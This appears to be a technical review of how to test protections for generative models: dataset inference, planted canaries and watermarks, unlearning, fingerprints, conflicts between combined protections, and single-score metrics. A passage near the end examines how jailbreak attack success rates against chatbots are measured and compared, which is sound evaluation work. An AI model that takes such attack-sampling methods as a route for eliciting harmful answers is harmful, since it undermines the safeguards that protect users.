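CDI's false positives look well controlled when the two sets of pictures it compares are alike. With 10,000 published pictures, the p-values averaged 0.000001 or less when the model had trained on them, and about 0.4 when it had not. In the second case, Dubiński and colleagues drew both sets at random from the same held-out pictures, so the sets matched by design. A painter who compares the pictures she chose to publish with those she kept back can't be sure that the two sets match.

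Small differences between the suspect text and the comparison text can make dataset inference give a false positive. In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) collected 1,400 posts by one blogger, shuffled them and fine-tuned a language model on 450. They then ran dataset inference on posts that the model had never seen, using other unseen posts for comparison. All five tests falsely indicated that the model had been trained on the suspect posts, with p-values of 0.002 or less. The two sets differed only because each post has its own subject, and a classifier that read only the text could barely tell them apart (AUC between 0.52 and 0.59). Zhao and colleagues warn that a dishonest author could supply mismatched posts on purpose.

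The remedy is to generate the comparison set. A language model learns the author's style and writes new endings for passages whose real endings are known. One classifier tries to tell real endings from generated ones by the text alone, and a second also receives the suspect model's responses. If the second does better, the responses must contain information that the text doesn't. The p-value was 0.01 for the blogger's posts that were used in training and 0.13 for those that weren't. On 16 other collections, the test was right every time at a threshold of 0.05, although four unused collections had p-values of only 0.06 to 0.09.

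It did much worse in a later trial. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tested it with 2,000 documents per set and a threshold of 0.1, and it was right in 12 of 32 cases. They attribute this to the sample being too small to train a good generator. The original method, which uses real unseen documents from the same source, was right in 28 of the 32. Overall, 201 of 335 tests, covering three methods and 25 language models, gave correct results. False positives appeared where the two sets differed in distribution, as the training and test parts of a benchmark often do.

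CDI therefore doesn't answer Zhang and colleagues' objection. Pooling makes the test more sensitive, but the arbitrator still has no model trained without the pictures, and pooling doesn't remove the effects of publication. A low p-value shows that the model responds differently to the two sets. That can be a good reason for a court to order the studio to disclose its training records, which would settle the question.

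### Estimating how much was used

A developer may have used only part of a collection, and US courts consider the amount used when they decide whether copying was fair. *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues, 2026) aims to estimate that share without any unpublished pictures. The owner uses an image generator to make a variation of each picture, and these variations serve as the unseen set. The generator must belong to a different family from the suspect model, because pictures made by one diffusion model are unusually easy for another. The owner also passes the original pictures through the generator's encoder and decoder, so that both sets carry the same technical traces.

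The method then treats the scores of the owner's pictures as a mixture:

$$p_U(s) = \pi\, p_M(s) + (1 - \pi)\, p_N(s)$$

Here $p_U$ is the distribution of scores over the whole collection, $p_M$ the distribution for pictures used in training, $p_N$ the distribution for unused ones, and $\pi$ the share used. The variations' scores provide an estimate of $p_N$, and an estimator then calculates the share of the collection that $p_N$ cannot explain.

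With 1,000 pictures, the estimated share was off by an average of 6 to 13 percentage points for four autoregressive generators, which build a picture piece by piece. For the one diffusion model, the average error was 22 to 28 points, depending on the estimator. If the studio had used half of the painter's pictures, an error of 22 points would put the estimate at 28% or 72%. Passing the originals through the encoder and decoder, a step meant to improve the estimates, made all four estimators less accurate for the diffusion model.

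The method takes about 43 minutes on one GPU, while an older method needs over 1,500 hours to train a single comparison model. But Łapacz and colleagues left out the case in which the developer used none of the pictures, on the grounds that dataset inference already covers it. Their results therefore include no samples under the null hypothesis, that the developer is innocent, and give no false positive rate. The estimate could help to set damages once the painter has proved by other means that the studio used her work.

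### Marks planted before release

Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence. One is that the model reproduces a long or distinctive item, which the copying test covers. The other two depend on marks that the owner plants in the data before publishing it.

The simplest is a canary, a random string with no meaning. A news site could give each article a random nine-digit number, or hide a string in the page's code where only a crawler would find it. To test a model, the site measures the model's error on the planted number and on the other numbers it might have drawn, and ranks them. If there were $N$ possible marks and the site requires the real one to rank among the best $k$, then

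$$\text{FPR} \le \frac{k}{N}$$

For any model that never saw the mark, however it behaves, at most $k$ of the $N$ possible marks can rank among its best $k$. The site chose its mark at random without regard to the model, so the chance that it chose one of those is at most $k/N$. Because the randomness comes from the owner's draw instead of from repeated training, nobody has to train another model. With a billion possible numbers and a rank in the top 1,000, the false positive rate is at most one in a million.

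For text, the owner can also use a watermark. A secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and the owner's software slightly favours green ones. A model trained on enough of this text will also favour them, so the owner can test for it by counting the green words in the model's output. Zhang and colleagues report that this works when as little as 5% of the training text carries the watermark. That share is realistic for a company's fine-tuning data, but not for one contributor to a web-scale dataset, since even the painter's 300 pictures would be only 0.00005% of 600 million.

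The painter could apply the same idea to her pictures by drawing one faint pattern at random from 10,000 and adding it to everything she publishes. If her pattern ranks in the top ten, the false positive rate is at most 0.1%. The guarantee depends on how she prepares:

- She has to plant the pattern before the studio collects its data. Dubiński and colleagues and Łapacz and colleagues both point out that marks do nothing for works already in a training set, so her existing 300 pictures are beyond help.
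- She has to fix the list of patterns, draw from it at random and deposit the result with a third party. Otherwise she could wait for the model, see which pattern it responds to most and claim to have chosen that one.
- The pattern must mean nothing and resemble nothing else, so that publishing it doesn't change other people's work. If a fan reposts a marked picture, the pattern goes with it, and a match then shows only that the model trained on some copy.
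- Buyers must not notice it, and it must survive the studio's processing. A studio that cleans its pictures first could remove the pattern, which would make the test miss the use but wouldn't lead to a false accusation.

The formula limits false accusations but doesn't guarantee detection. A pattern in 300 of 600 million training pictures may have no detectable effect on the model, and the painter would have to train models on marked pictures herself to find out.

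### A checklist for the painter's evidence

Before accepting a result, a judge or the studio should ask four questions.

- Where do the unused pictures come from? If the painter picked them after the dispute began, she could have picked ones that make the test succeed. An arbitrator should draw them at random from a list that she registered earlier. If they are synthetic, she should show results for models known not to have trained on her work.
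- Do they match the published pictures in date and style? A blind classifier should be unable to separate the two sets, but the blogger's case shows that even this is not enough. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025), which tests models through their text output alone, reports that its false positive rate for one model was highest on Gutenberg, a collection of old books, and suggests that the test may have mistaken the books' style for a sign of training.
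- How many separate works does the test pool? Ten photographs of one painting are not ten paintings. For the blogger, taking more passages from each post made the mismatch larger. The number should also be enough for a model with a similar amount of training data that saw each picture about as often, and the threshold should be stricter if the painter tested several models.
- What does a negative result mean? It is inconclusive. With 1,000 pictures that LDM256 really had trained on, CDI missed the use three times in four. The studio therefore can't present a negative result as proof that it never used her pictures, and would have to show its training records instead. Zarzecki and colleagues also regard openness about training data as the most reliable evidence, with statistical tests as a supplement.

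## Testing a model that carries several protections

Each test so far examined a model with a single protection. The studio wants to make its claims about one file, so it would remove the 200 paintings and the painter's style from the same weights, then add a lock and a fingerprint. Because each step can undo part of an earlier one, the studio also has to test the finished model.

### A fingerprint that unlearning weakens

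Suppose the studio embeds a fingerprint in its model by fine-tuning, then makes the model unlearn the painter's style. Its ownership test sends a model 100 secret queries and requires at least 50 correct answers (both numbers are invented).

| Model | Pictures showing the style | Secret queries answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 80% | 0% |
| Fingerprint only | 80% | 95% |
| Unlearning only | 4% | 0% |
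| Fingerprint, then unlearning | 4% | 60% |
| Unlearning, then fingerprint | 12% | 95% |

Separate tests would produce only the first three rows, and both protections would pass. When the studio applies both, with the fingerprint first, the fingerprint loses 35 percentage points. A quick ownership check might not reveal this loss, because a model that answers 60% of the queries still answers at least 50 out of 100 about 98% of the time. The loss matters once a thief fine-tunes the copy. If fine-tuning removes 15 points, the model with only a fingerprint drops to 80% and almost always passes, while the model with both protections drops to 45% and passes about 18% of the time.

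Unlearning the style before embedding the fingerprint preserves the fingerprint, but the fine-tuning that embeds it brings back some of the style, much as fine-tuning on unrelated pictures did in Suriyakumar and colleagues' experiments. The studio can't always choose the order. If, after the release, a second painter asks to have their style removed, the studio has to run unlearning on a model that already carries the fingerprint, then test both protections again.

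### Filling in the matrix

The general form of this table is a matrix with a row for each version of the model and a column for each primary metric, plus columns for picture quality. The studio can fill it in as follows:

1. Measure the unprotected model on every metric.
2. Apply each protection alone and measure it on every metric, including those of the other protections.
3. Apply the protections in pairs, in both orders.
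4. Build the finished model and repeat the robustness tests on it, since an attack on one protection changes weights that the others depend on.
5. Compare each combined result with the result for the same protection alone.

The last step is to decide how much loss is too much. Szyller and Asokan (2022), in *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, set a minimum gain for each protection on its own and a maximum loss when it is combined with another. A pair conflicts if either protection, or the model's ordinary accuracy, loses more than its limit. They allowed a watermark to lose 30 points and accuracy to lose 10, so the invented fingerprint would count as a conflict. The studio could set a better limit by using its own ownership test to find how many points the fingerprint can lose and still survive a thief's fine-tuning.

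Training runs vary, so Szyller and Asokan trained each singly protected model five times and each pair ten times, more than 1,000 models in all. They first tested whether the results for models with combined protections differed from those for models with one. If they did, they tested whether the difference was reliably within the limit. The second test is useful even when the first finds no difference, because a small experiment can miss a large loss.

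The number of versions to test grows quickly with the number of protections. Four protections give 12 ordered pairs, and trying every subset in every order takes 65 versions. A smaller plan needs ten: the unprotected model, four models with one protection each, the finished model, and four copies of the finished model that each leave one protection out. If the fingerprint recovers when the studio leaves out unlearning, the studio has found the cause and can test fingerprinting and unlearning together in both orders.

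### Losses in an unexpected column

Szyller and Asokan combined two ownership signals with two other protections in small image classifiers, and their results show why each protection should be tested with every metric. The first signal was a watermark, made by training the model to give fixed labels to 100 unrelated pictures. The second was a data mark, an invisible pattern in 10% of the training pictures. It counts as detected if its score is above 0.01.

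Private training adds noise and limits how much any one picture can influence the weights. Adversarial training uses pictures altered to fool the classifier, and robustness is the model's accuracy on such pictures. These are the results for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes:

| Ownership signal | Combined with | Signal alone | Signal together | Robustness alone | Robustness together |
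|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | Private training | 99% | 30% | – | – |
| Watermark | Adversarial training | 99% | 99% | 69% | 51% |
| Data mark | Private training | 0.191 | 0.110 | – | – |
| Data mark | Adversarial training | 0.191 | 0.000 | 69% | 69% |

The watermark is intact in the second row, and the loss appears only in the robustness column. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by at most seven points in any row, so a tester who checked only general quality would have found no conflict.

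A third signal, dataset inference, stayed strong in every combination, but it falsely flagged models that had trained only on different pictures of the same kind. The matrix therefore needs a column for false positives, because without it the least reliable ownership test can look like the most compatible one.

### Predicting which pairs will conflict

*Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) gives two causes of conflict between protections. A later protection may remove a weakness that an earlier one relies on, or it may overwrite the earlier one's changes. The watermark in the first row of the table is an example of the first cause, because it relies on the model memorising 100 unusual pictures, and private training limits memorisation.

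The studio could run into the same problem. The natural fingerprint that Huang and colleagues propose often depends on memorised pictures, so making the model forget them may erase the fingerprint. A pattern the painter planted in her pictures could fade for a similar reason.

Duddu and colleagues turned the two causes into a short set of questions. They predict a conflict if both protections act at the same stage, such as training, and the later one changes the whole model. If the protections act at different stages, the question is whether the earlier one uses a weakness that the later one reduces. On 30 new combinations, their predictions had a balanced accuracy of 86% (the average of the accuracies on conflicting and compatible pairs). The older rule, that protections are compatible if they act at different stages, reached 36%, which is worse than guessing.

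Under these questions, fine-tuning for a fingerprint and fine-tuning for unlearning conflict in either order, with the second weakening the first, as in the invented table. The questions don't cover lost picture quality, and Duddu and colleagues tested them only on classifiers. The studio should use them to decide which pairs to test first.

A protection can also affect a risk that no one in the project is working on. For example, adversarial training can make a model leak more about its training data. *SoK* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023), a survey of such side effects, suggests that overfitting and memorisation explain many of them. *Amulet* (2025), a software library for testing combinations, separates these side effects from conflicts between protections. So the studio should keep the copying test in the matrix even for a version with no protection against copying.

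Some columns need a note saying which result counts as success. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) describes marks that testers plant in data to check unlearning, which succeeds if the model no longer recognises the mark. If the painter has planted a pattern and the studio then unlearns her pictures, the pattern should disappear from the model, and she would lose her evidence that the studio used them. She should run her test and deposit the result before she asks for removal.

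Unlearning can also remove a fingerprint. Xiong and colleagues point out that an owner may have to reveal a secret prompt and its answer to prove a theft in court. The thief can pass these to an accomplice, who makes another stolen copy forget them. Older fingerprints failed under this kind of unlearning, but iSeal, in which the judge uses a new hidden sentence each time, did not.

### How much the order matters

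The broadest test of ordering covers language models. Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, ran 417 combinations of three kinds of change: editing facts, compressing the model, and unlearning hazardous knowledge. For a pair of changes and one metric scored from 0 to 1, let $a$ be the score in one order and $b$ the score in the other. They report

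$$\text{order-free error} = 1 - \max(a, b), \qquad \text{order sensitivity} = |a - b|$$

The invented fingerprint has a low order-free error (0.05), which means that at least one order works, and a high order sensitivity (0.35), which means that the choice of order matters.

Editing a fact resembles embedding a fingerprint, because both teach the model a chosen answer to a chosen question. When Kolbeinsson and colleagues combined one editing method with an unlearning method called gradient difference, the edits succeeded every time when the methods were applied in one order and about 44% of the time in the other. With RMU, another unlearning method, the edits succeeded every time in either order. The studio may therefore gain more by changing its unlearning method than by changing the order.

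Some of these differences did not show up in scores on general exams. When an editing method was combined with the pruning method Wanda, the order in which they were applied changed the success of the edits by 24 points but made no difference on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test.

Routine steps such as compression belong in the matrix too. The order of compression and RMU changed the result on the hazardous-knowledge test by 18 points with GPTQ compression, but by only one point with AWQ. Retraining to restore quality can also weaken protection. Jin and colleagues present their pruning of FLUX as a complement to concept unlearning. When they retrained the moderately pruned model to restore its picture quality, the share of pictures with protected features rose by 1.5 to 2.4 points in every category.

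### Perturbed pictures and later unlearning

An artist may perturb pictures before publishing them and later ask a developer to make a model unlearn them. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this sequence on image classifiers in *SoK*, a review of 187 works with new experiments. They perturbed 90% of the pictures in one class and left the other 10% clean. They then made the model forget the perturbed pictures by three methods: fine-tuning on the remaining data, gradient ascent (which reverses training on the pictures to be forgotten), and influence functions (which estimate how those pictures changed the weights and subtract the effect).

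The table shows the model's accuracy for one class and one type of perturbation, under the stronger of two fine-tuning settings. The model never trained on the clean originals of the perturbed pictures.

| Model | Perturbed pictures | Their clean originals | Test pictures of all classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 100% | 67.7% | 81.6% |
| Retrained without the perturbed pictures | 6.7% | 69.7% | 81.9% |
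| Fine-tuned to forget them | 2.3% | 76.4% | 67.1% |

By the first column, fine-tuning made the model forget the pictures even better than retraining did. But it also made the model better at recognising the originals, which the perturbation was meant to stop it from learning. This did not happen in every class, and it depended on the learning rate. Zhang and colleagues also found that none of the three methods consistently reduced the success of membership inference on the originals to the retrained model's level, and that unlearning sometimes increased it.

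Invisible changes to pictures don't always interfere with unlearning. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Invisible Watermarks, Visible Gains* that ordinary watermarks had almost no effect on unlearning, whether they were present during training or only during testing. This may be because watermarks carry a message and aren't meant to disturb learning. Sun and colleagues unlearned by retraining a classifier from scratch, to keep the errors of approximate methods out of the comparison, so their result doesn't cover the three methods that caused problems for perturbed pictures.

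They then designed a watermark that makes unlearning easier. A network learns to place the mark, a separate optimisation computes the model after unlearning, and the network adjusts the mark to improve that result. They report gains for both classifiers and image generators, especially for data that is hard to forget. Protections can therefore help each other, although Szyller and Asokan's framework assumes that a combination never performs better than its best component.

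### Shallow forgetting

Zhang and colleagues call forgetting shallow when a model fails on the removed data but a small change to its weights would restore the ability. To test this, they trained the altered classifiers on 10% of the forgotten class's clean images while limiting the total distance the weights could move. As a control, they did the same with a model retrained without the class.

After gradient ascent or influence functions, accuracy on the forgotten class returned almost to its level before unlearning. After fine-tuning, it stayed close to the control's. Fine-tuning therefore erased whole classes most thoroughly, but it was also the method that sometimes improved recognition of the originals when a class mixed perturbed and clean pictures. Perturbation helped in that classes with perturbed pictures mostly stayed forgotten better than clean ones.

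The only test on text used the language model Mistral 7B, trained on sentences with inserted patterns meant to distract it from the real task. On one of three tasks, accuracy was 76.1% before unlearning and 66.1% after retraining without the task. Each of three unlearning methods instead raised accuracy, to between 79.6% and 80.7%. Another task seemed forgotten at first, but modest changes to the weights restored it. None of these experiments used an image generator, so the studio can use their procedure but not their numbers.

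Shallow forgetting would also threaten a fingerprint made by unlearning. *ForgetMark* (2026) makes a language model forget a small set of answers to secret prompts, and the owner later checks whether those answers have become unusually unlikely. If ordinary fine-tuning restored the answers, the owner would lose this proof of ownership.

Zhang and colleagues also give a mathematical limit on recovery. The tester adds random noise of size $\sigma$ to the weights many times and measures accuracy on the forgotten data each time. To cover any shift of the weights up to a distance $\eta$ with probability $q$, the tester reads off the accuracy at the percentile

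$$\bar{q} = \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(q) + \frac{\eta}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $q = 0.9$ and $\eta$ half as large as $\sigma$, that is the 96th percentile of the measured accuracies. If $\eta$ is twice $\sigma$, it is the 99.95th, and the tester needs thousands of noisy copies to estimate it. The limit applies to weights that carry the same random noise after the shift, and it doesn't cover an attacker who moves them further than $\eta$. Fine-tuning on the painter's 20 pictures for a day may well do that, so the studio still has to run that attack on the finished model.

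## Whether the results can be compared on one metric

The studio now has a matrix with a row for each version of its model and a column for each test. A games company that wants to license the model is unlikely to read the matrix. It will ask whether the model is better protected than a competitor's, and it would like a single number as the answer.

### The case for one number

Asking for a single metric is reasonable because people have to choose. A buyer licenses one model, a regulator approves or refuses a product, and a leaderboard ranks one model first. If testers publish only separate scores, readers will combine them using their own weights, which nobody else can check. Publishing a formula at least lets others criticize the weights.

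Separate metrics also let each developer advertise the one that most favors its method. Suppose ten equally good methods take five unrelated tests. Each method has a 41% chance ($1 - 0.9^5$) of coming first in at least one, so on average about four of the ten developers can truthfully claim a best result. Mansi and colleagues built their shared benchmark partly because researchers had tested methods under different conditions, which obscured how much the methods reduced picture quality.

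A combined score can also expose a method that succeeds by breaking the model. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *K-Bench*, test whether language models that work as agents, with search and other tools, still reveal personal details they should have forgotten. Their K-Score multiplies three factors:

$$K = (1 - \text{leakage}) \times (1 - \text{change on other people}) \times (1 - \text{added breakdowns})$$

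The second factor falls when the model's answers about people it should remember change, and the third falls when more of its runs end without a proper answer. On Llama 3.1 8B, gradient ascent cut leakage from 0.77 to zero, but every run broke down. The method's K-Score was 0.09, below the untreated model's 0.23. If Yu and colleagues had ranked methods by leakage alone, gradient ascent would have come first.

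Results from social choice theory, the study of how to combine voters' preferences, limit what such formulas can do. *Metritocracy* (2025) cites a result by Zhang and Hardt that extends Arrow's impossibility theorem to benchmarks. In the simplest problem case, A beats B on two of three metrics, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so a majority vote has no winner. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) gives conditions under which majority voting produces a consistent ranking, even if some metrics count more than others. One condition, single-peakedness, requires that the methods can be ordered along a line so that each metric has a best point and ranks methods lower the further they are from it in either direction. One removal method at several strengths might meet this condition, but locks, proof of ownership and protection against copying have no obvious common order.

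Some combined rankings are also fairly stable. *When Metrics Disagree* (2026) compared ways of combining scores for models that fill gaps in databases of facts. Three of the combined scores gave largely the same ranking when the researchers removed a metric or some of the models. So a single score can make sense, and it would be useful to test the obvious candidates on protection methods.

### FID changes direction with the goal

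FID is the easiest shared measure to collect because almost every paper on image generators reports it. The lock in the last row of this table is GoodDiffusion's, and the other figures come from CopyrightMeter, the test bench Xu and colleagues published in November 2024.

| What the tester wants to know | Pictures compared | Good FID | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did removing a concept harm other prompts? | Altered model's pictures and real photographs | Low | At most 16.95, against 16.21 before removal |
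| Is the concept gone? | Altered and original models' pictures of it | High | 311 with ESD |
| Does a perturbed artwork still look right? | Perturbed and original artworks | Low | About 110 with Mist |
| Do imitations of the perturbed artwork fail? | Imitations and original artworks | High | About 400 with Mist, 150 without it |
| Does a watermark spoil the pictures? | Marked and original pictures | Low | Below 80 for three watermarks |
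| Does a lock work? | Pictures made with and without the key, each against a reference set | Low with the key, high without it | 28.3 and 378.8 |

Averaging these scores is meaningless. Mist scores 110 on the artworks and 400 on the imitations, an average of 255. A method that badly damaged the artworks (400) and allowed good imitations (110) would have the same average.

A tester could reverse the sign wherever a high FID is good, but the points would still not be equivalent. The studio will accept at most a one-point loss of quality for its paying customers. Glaze raised the FID of imitations from 206 to 212, which Xu and colleagues count as limited protection. A high FID can also come from a broken model, since a model that produced static for every request would seem to have lost the painter's style.

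Two metrics can also rank the same protection methods in opposite orders. LPIPS uses a neural network to measure how different two pictures look, and a lower score means they look more alike. By LPIPS, PhotoGuard's perturbed pictures were slightly closer to the originals than Anti-DreamBooth's (about 0.095 against 0.1), but by FID they were much further away (over 180 against about 80). Xu and colleagues suggest that LPIPS reflects the visual details of each picture, while FID compares whole collections. They also noticed that PhotoGuard's pictures looked stretched, a visible flaw that a tester who reported only LPIPS would have missed.

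FID can't be used to test the studio's other claims, because it can't be used to detect copying or to determine who owns a model or whose pictures trained it.

### Attack success rate counts different events

The attack success rate looks more promising, because it is always a percentage and the owner always wants it low. But a rate of 5% means something different for each of the studio's claims:

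| Claim | What counts as a success | What 5% means |
|---|---|---|
| The 200 paintings | The model copies a painting | Attackers can extract ten paintings |
| The painter's style | A picture shows the style again | One picture in 20 imitates her |
| The lock | A stolen copy beats the best free model | One attempt in 20 breaks the lock |
| Ownership | The test misses a stolen copy | One thief in 20 escapes |
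| Use of a painter's work | The test misses a model trained on her pictures | One such model in 20 goes unnoticed |

A 5% success rate for thieves is close to total failure for the lock, because one successful thief can publish the repaired file and then nobody else needs a key. The same rate may be quite good for proving ownership, though it doesn't include false accusations.

Attack success rates often can't be compared even for one kind of attack. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) discusses a study of chatbot jailbreaks that reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. The study collected 392 answers to each harmful request with its own method and judged the most promising one, but collected only one answer with the rival. If each answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 answers give a 98% chance of at least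 one harmful answer.

Researchers ran a control that many jailbreak studies leave out. They sent each of 160 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times without a jailbreak, and 83% of the requests got at least one answer that their judge counted as harmful. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88% on that model with about as many tries. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but the jailbreak may have added little.

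Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that success rates can be soundly compared when they estimate quantities worth comparing and each rate is a valid measurement of its quantity. The second condition can fail even when the same judge scores both systems with the same overall accuracy. Suppose two systems each give harmful answers half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. If it catches 90% of the first system's harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless ones, it reports a rate of 60%. If it catches 76% of the second system's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, it reports 46%. A style classifier that works better on one altered model than another would distort the studio's results in the same way.

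### Weighted scores and changing winners

The tester could also put every result on a scale from 0 to 1 and take a weighted average. Suppose the studio has two versions of its finished model. Version A removes the painter's style more thoroughly, and version B has the stronger lock. On each metric, the tester gives the best version 1 and the worst 0, and places any others proportionally between them.

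| Version | Pictures showing the style after an attack | Cost of breaking the lock | Score, equal weights | Score, 60% weight on style | Score, equal weights, with C added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 80% | $0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 5% | $300 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| B | 30% | $500 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| C (lock only) | 80% | $2,000 | – | – | 0.50 |

B scores higher than A at equal weights, but A does once the style counts for more than about 55%. Then someone adds version C, which has a much stronger lock but no unlearning. The studio can't use C because of its promise to the painter, and A and B have not changed. But C's lock costs $2,000 to break, so the gap between $300 and $500 is much smaller on the new scale, and A now scores higher than B.

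The tester can prevent this by fixing the ends of each scale in advance, but whether A or B scores higher still depends on the weights. The average also lets a strength offset a failure, so one version comes out first even though none meets both of the studio's claims. The studio claimed that its lock would hold against a thief with $2,000, but the locks in A and B both fail against a thief with far less. C meets the claim about the lock but not the one about the style.

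Economists who build national indices have the same difficulty. *A Comparative Review of Methods to Create a Composite Index* (2026) used more than ten methods to rank ten countries by wellbeing. One country, with a high income and near-zero environmental performance, came first under one statistical method. It came last or near last under most methods that limit how much a high score on one measure can offset a low score on another. Countries with balanced results moved by two places at most. Protections rarely have balanced results, since each targets one risk.

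A harmonic mean limits how much a high score on one measure can make up for a low score on another, but the choice of which scores to include can still reverse a ranking. *OpenUnlearning* compared eight ways of making a language model forget invented authors. Its combined score is the harmonic mean of the scores for forgetting, privacy (how closely the model resembles one retrained without the data) and utility. It also published the ranking without the privacy score. The table shows four of the eight methods, with the retrained model for reference.

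| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Combined score | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 (1st) | 0.49 (6th) |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 (2nd) | 0.53 (5th) |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 (2nd) |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 (8th) | 0.87 (1st) |
| Retrained without the authors | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 |

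GradDiff goes from last to first when privacy is left out of the score. It suppresses the authors so strongly that the model no longer behaves like one that was never trained on them, and only the privacy score penalises this. The last entry in the final column, 0.47, is the harmonic mean of the retrained model's forgetting and utility scores. The paper prints 0.58 there too, which is the value with privacy included. At 0.47, the retrained model ranks below six of the eight methods, so without privacy a method can score higher by forgetting more than a model that never learned the data.

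First place is often the least stable part of a ranking. *BenchScope* (2026) examined a leaderboard that ranks 4,576 language models by their average score on six benchmarks. When the benchmarks were weighted randomly, the leader changed in 38% of trials, and 23 different models reached the top. Dropping one benchmark barely changed the overall order (rank correlation 0.946), but the leader fell to fourth. The ranking can therefore give a buyer a rough idea of which models are good, but it is not a sound reason to license a model just because it ranks first.

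### Expected loss in money

Money is the most coherent of the common units. For each way in which a protection can fail, the studio multiplies the chance $p_i$ that it happens within a year by its cost $c_i$, and adds up the products:

$$\text{expected loss} = \sum_i p_i\, c_i$$

Measuring losses in dollars puts a copied painting, a broken lock and a false accusation on one scale, with weights based on real consequences rather than a tester's preferences. The same total can include the cost of the protection itself.

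The difficulty is finding the numbers. Shi and colleagues list dozens of metrics for these protections, and none is in money. Suppose that a successful claim by the painter would cost the studio $500,000, and that the studio guesses the other figures for versions A and B:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the painter wins a claim | 1% | 4% |
| Chance that a thief repairs and sells a copy | 20% | 15% |
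| Expected loss if a theft costs $200,000 | $45,000 | $50,000 |
| Expected loss if a theft costs $400,000 | $85,000 | $80,000 |

The choice reverses when a theft costs $300,000, and few studios could say whether their own losses would be above or below that. With a theft at $200,000, it also reverses if the painter's chance of winning against version B is 2% instead of 4%, a difference no laboratory test could detect. An attack success rate measures how often attacks succeed, but not how many people will try, how many of them will profit or what a court will award. The lock also affects how many people try, because thieves will go elsewhere if it is known to be expensive to break.

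The sum depends on whose losses it includes. The painter loses nothing when someone steals the studio's model, so she prefers A whatever a theft costs the studio. A false accusation mainly hurts the accused developer, so a studio that counts only its own losses will accuse too freely. The calculation is still useful inside one company, mostly for finding which unknown matters to the decision. In this case, the studio should estimate the cost of a theft more carefully before it runs another test.

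### What CopyrightMeter put on a common footing

Earlier studies had tested protections on different versions of Stable Diffusion, so readers could not tell whether a difference came from the method or the model. Xu and colleagues ran 17 protections and 16 attacks on version 1.5. They count ten metrics, though they name only eight. The protections perturb artworks, remove concepts or add watermarks. They assessed all three types for fidelity, efficacy and resilience (their terms for retained utility, effectiveness and robustness).

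Sixteen of the 17 methods did not withstand the attacks. The best method depended on which property mattered most. Mist spoiled imitations most but altered the artworks more than Anti-DreamBooth did, and ESD removed concepts most thoroughly but was relatively weak under attack. Glaze offered little protection to begin with, so it would have ranked near the top if resilience were measured as the loss of protection under attack.

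The results also depended on the imitator's tools. Xu and colleagues first fine-tuned with DreamBooth, which learns a subject or style from a few pictures, and then tried a standard fine-tuning script. Glaze did better against the script and PhotoGuard did better against DreamBooth.

CopyrightMeter therefore uses the same model, much of the same data and the same evaluation questions across protection types, but not the same metrics. It measures efficacy with FID and CLIP scores for perturbations and concept removal, and with detection accuracy for watermarks. It gives no total score. Even methods of the same type were not all tested against the same attacks. UCE saves its altered model in a format that ruled out further fine-tuning, so the strongest attacks could not run on it. Two methods that act only while the model runs were tested against two of the five attacks.

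CopyrightMeter also covers less than the studio's list. It does not test locks, the copying of particular training images or proof that a dataset was used, and its watermark results leave out false positive rates and forgeries. Some of its results are also dated. The Tree-Ring watermark kept nearly 100% accuracy under every attack in CopyrightMeter, but it failed about half the time in later removal tests by PAI's designers.

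### Comparisons that hold

Two methods can be ranked together if they are claimed to do the same thing and the tester uses the same primary metric, starting model and attacker's budget for both. They must also reduce the model's utility by the same amount, which usually means adjusting their strength. Suppose method X leaves the painter's style in 4% of pictures but makes the model nine points worse at other styles, while method Y leaves it in 8% and makes the model three points worse. The studio allows a loss of three points. If the tester weakens X until the loss is three points and X then leaves the style in 15% of pictures, Y is the better choice.

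Sometimes even this adjustment is unnecessary. In *OpenUnlearning*'s comparison, AltPO matched or beat IdkDPO on forgetting, privacy and utility, so no choice of positive weights for these three measures could put IdkDPO ahead.

The requirement that methods make the same claim is stricter than it looks. Yu and colleagues tested ECO, which scrambles a name in the user's question before the model processes it. On Mistral 7B, ECO scored 0.911, above the 0.871 of a model retrained without the secrets. ECO was also given the exact names to scramble, information no real filter could have. It may deserve the higher score for suppression, but it fails at removal because the secrets were still in the model's weights.

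A ranking of methods on one model may not hold on another. Of the 20 published methods that Yu and colleagues ranked, FLAT came first on Llama 3.1 8B, RMU on Mistral 7B and LoKU on Qwen3.5 9B. FLAT and LoKU each made the agent break down on at least one of the other two models. Yu and colleagues also keep separate scores for secrets in the weights, in the prompt and in a searchable database, because an average would hide how much a method's performance depends on where the secret is.

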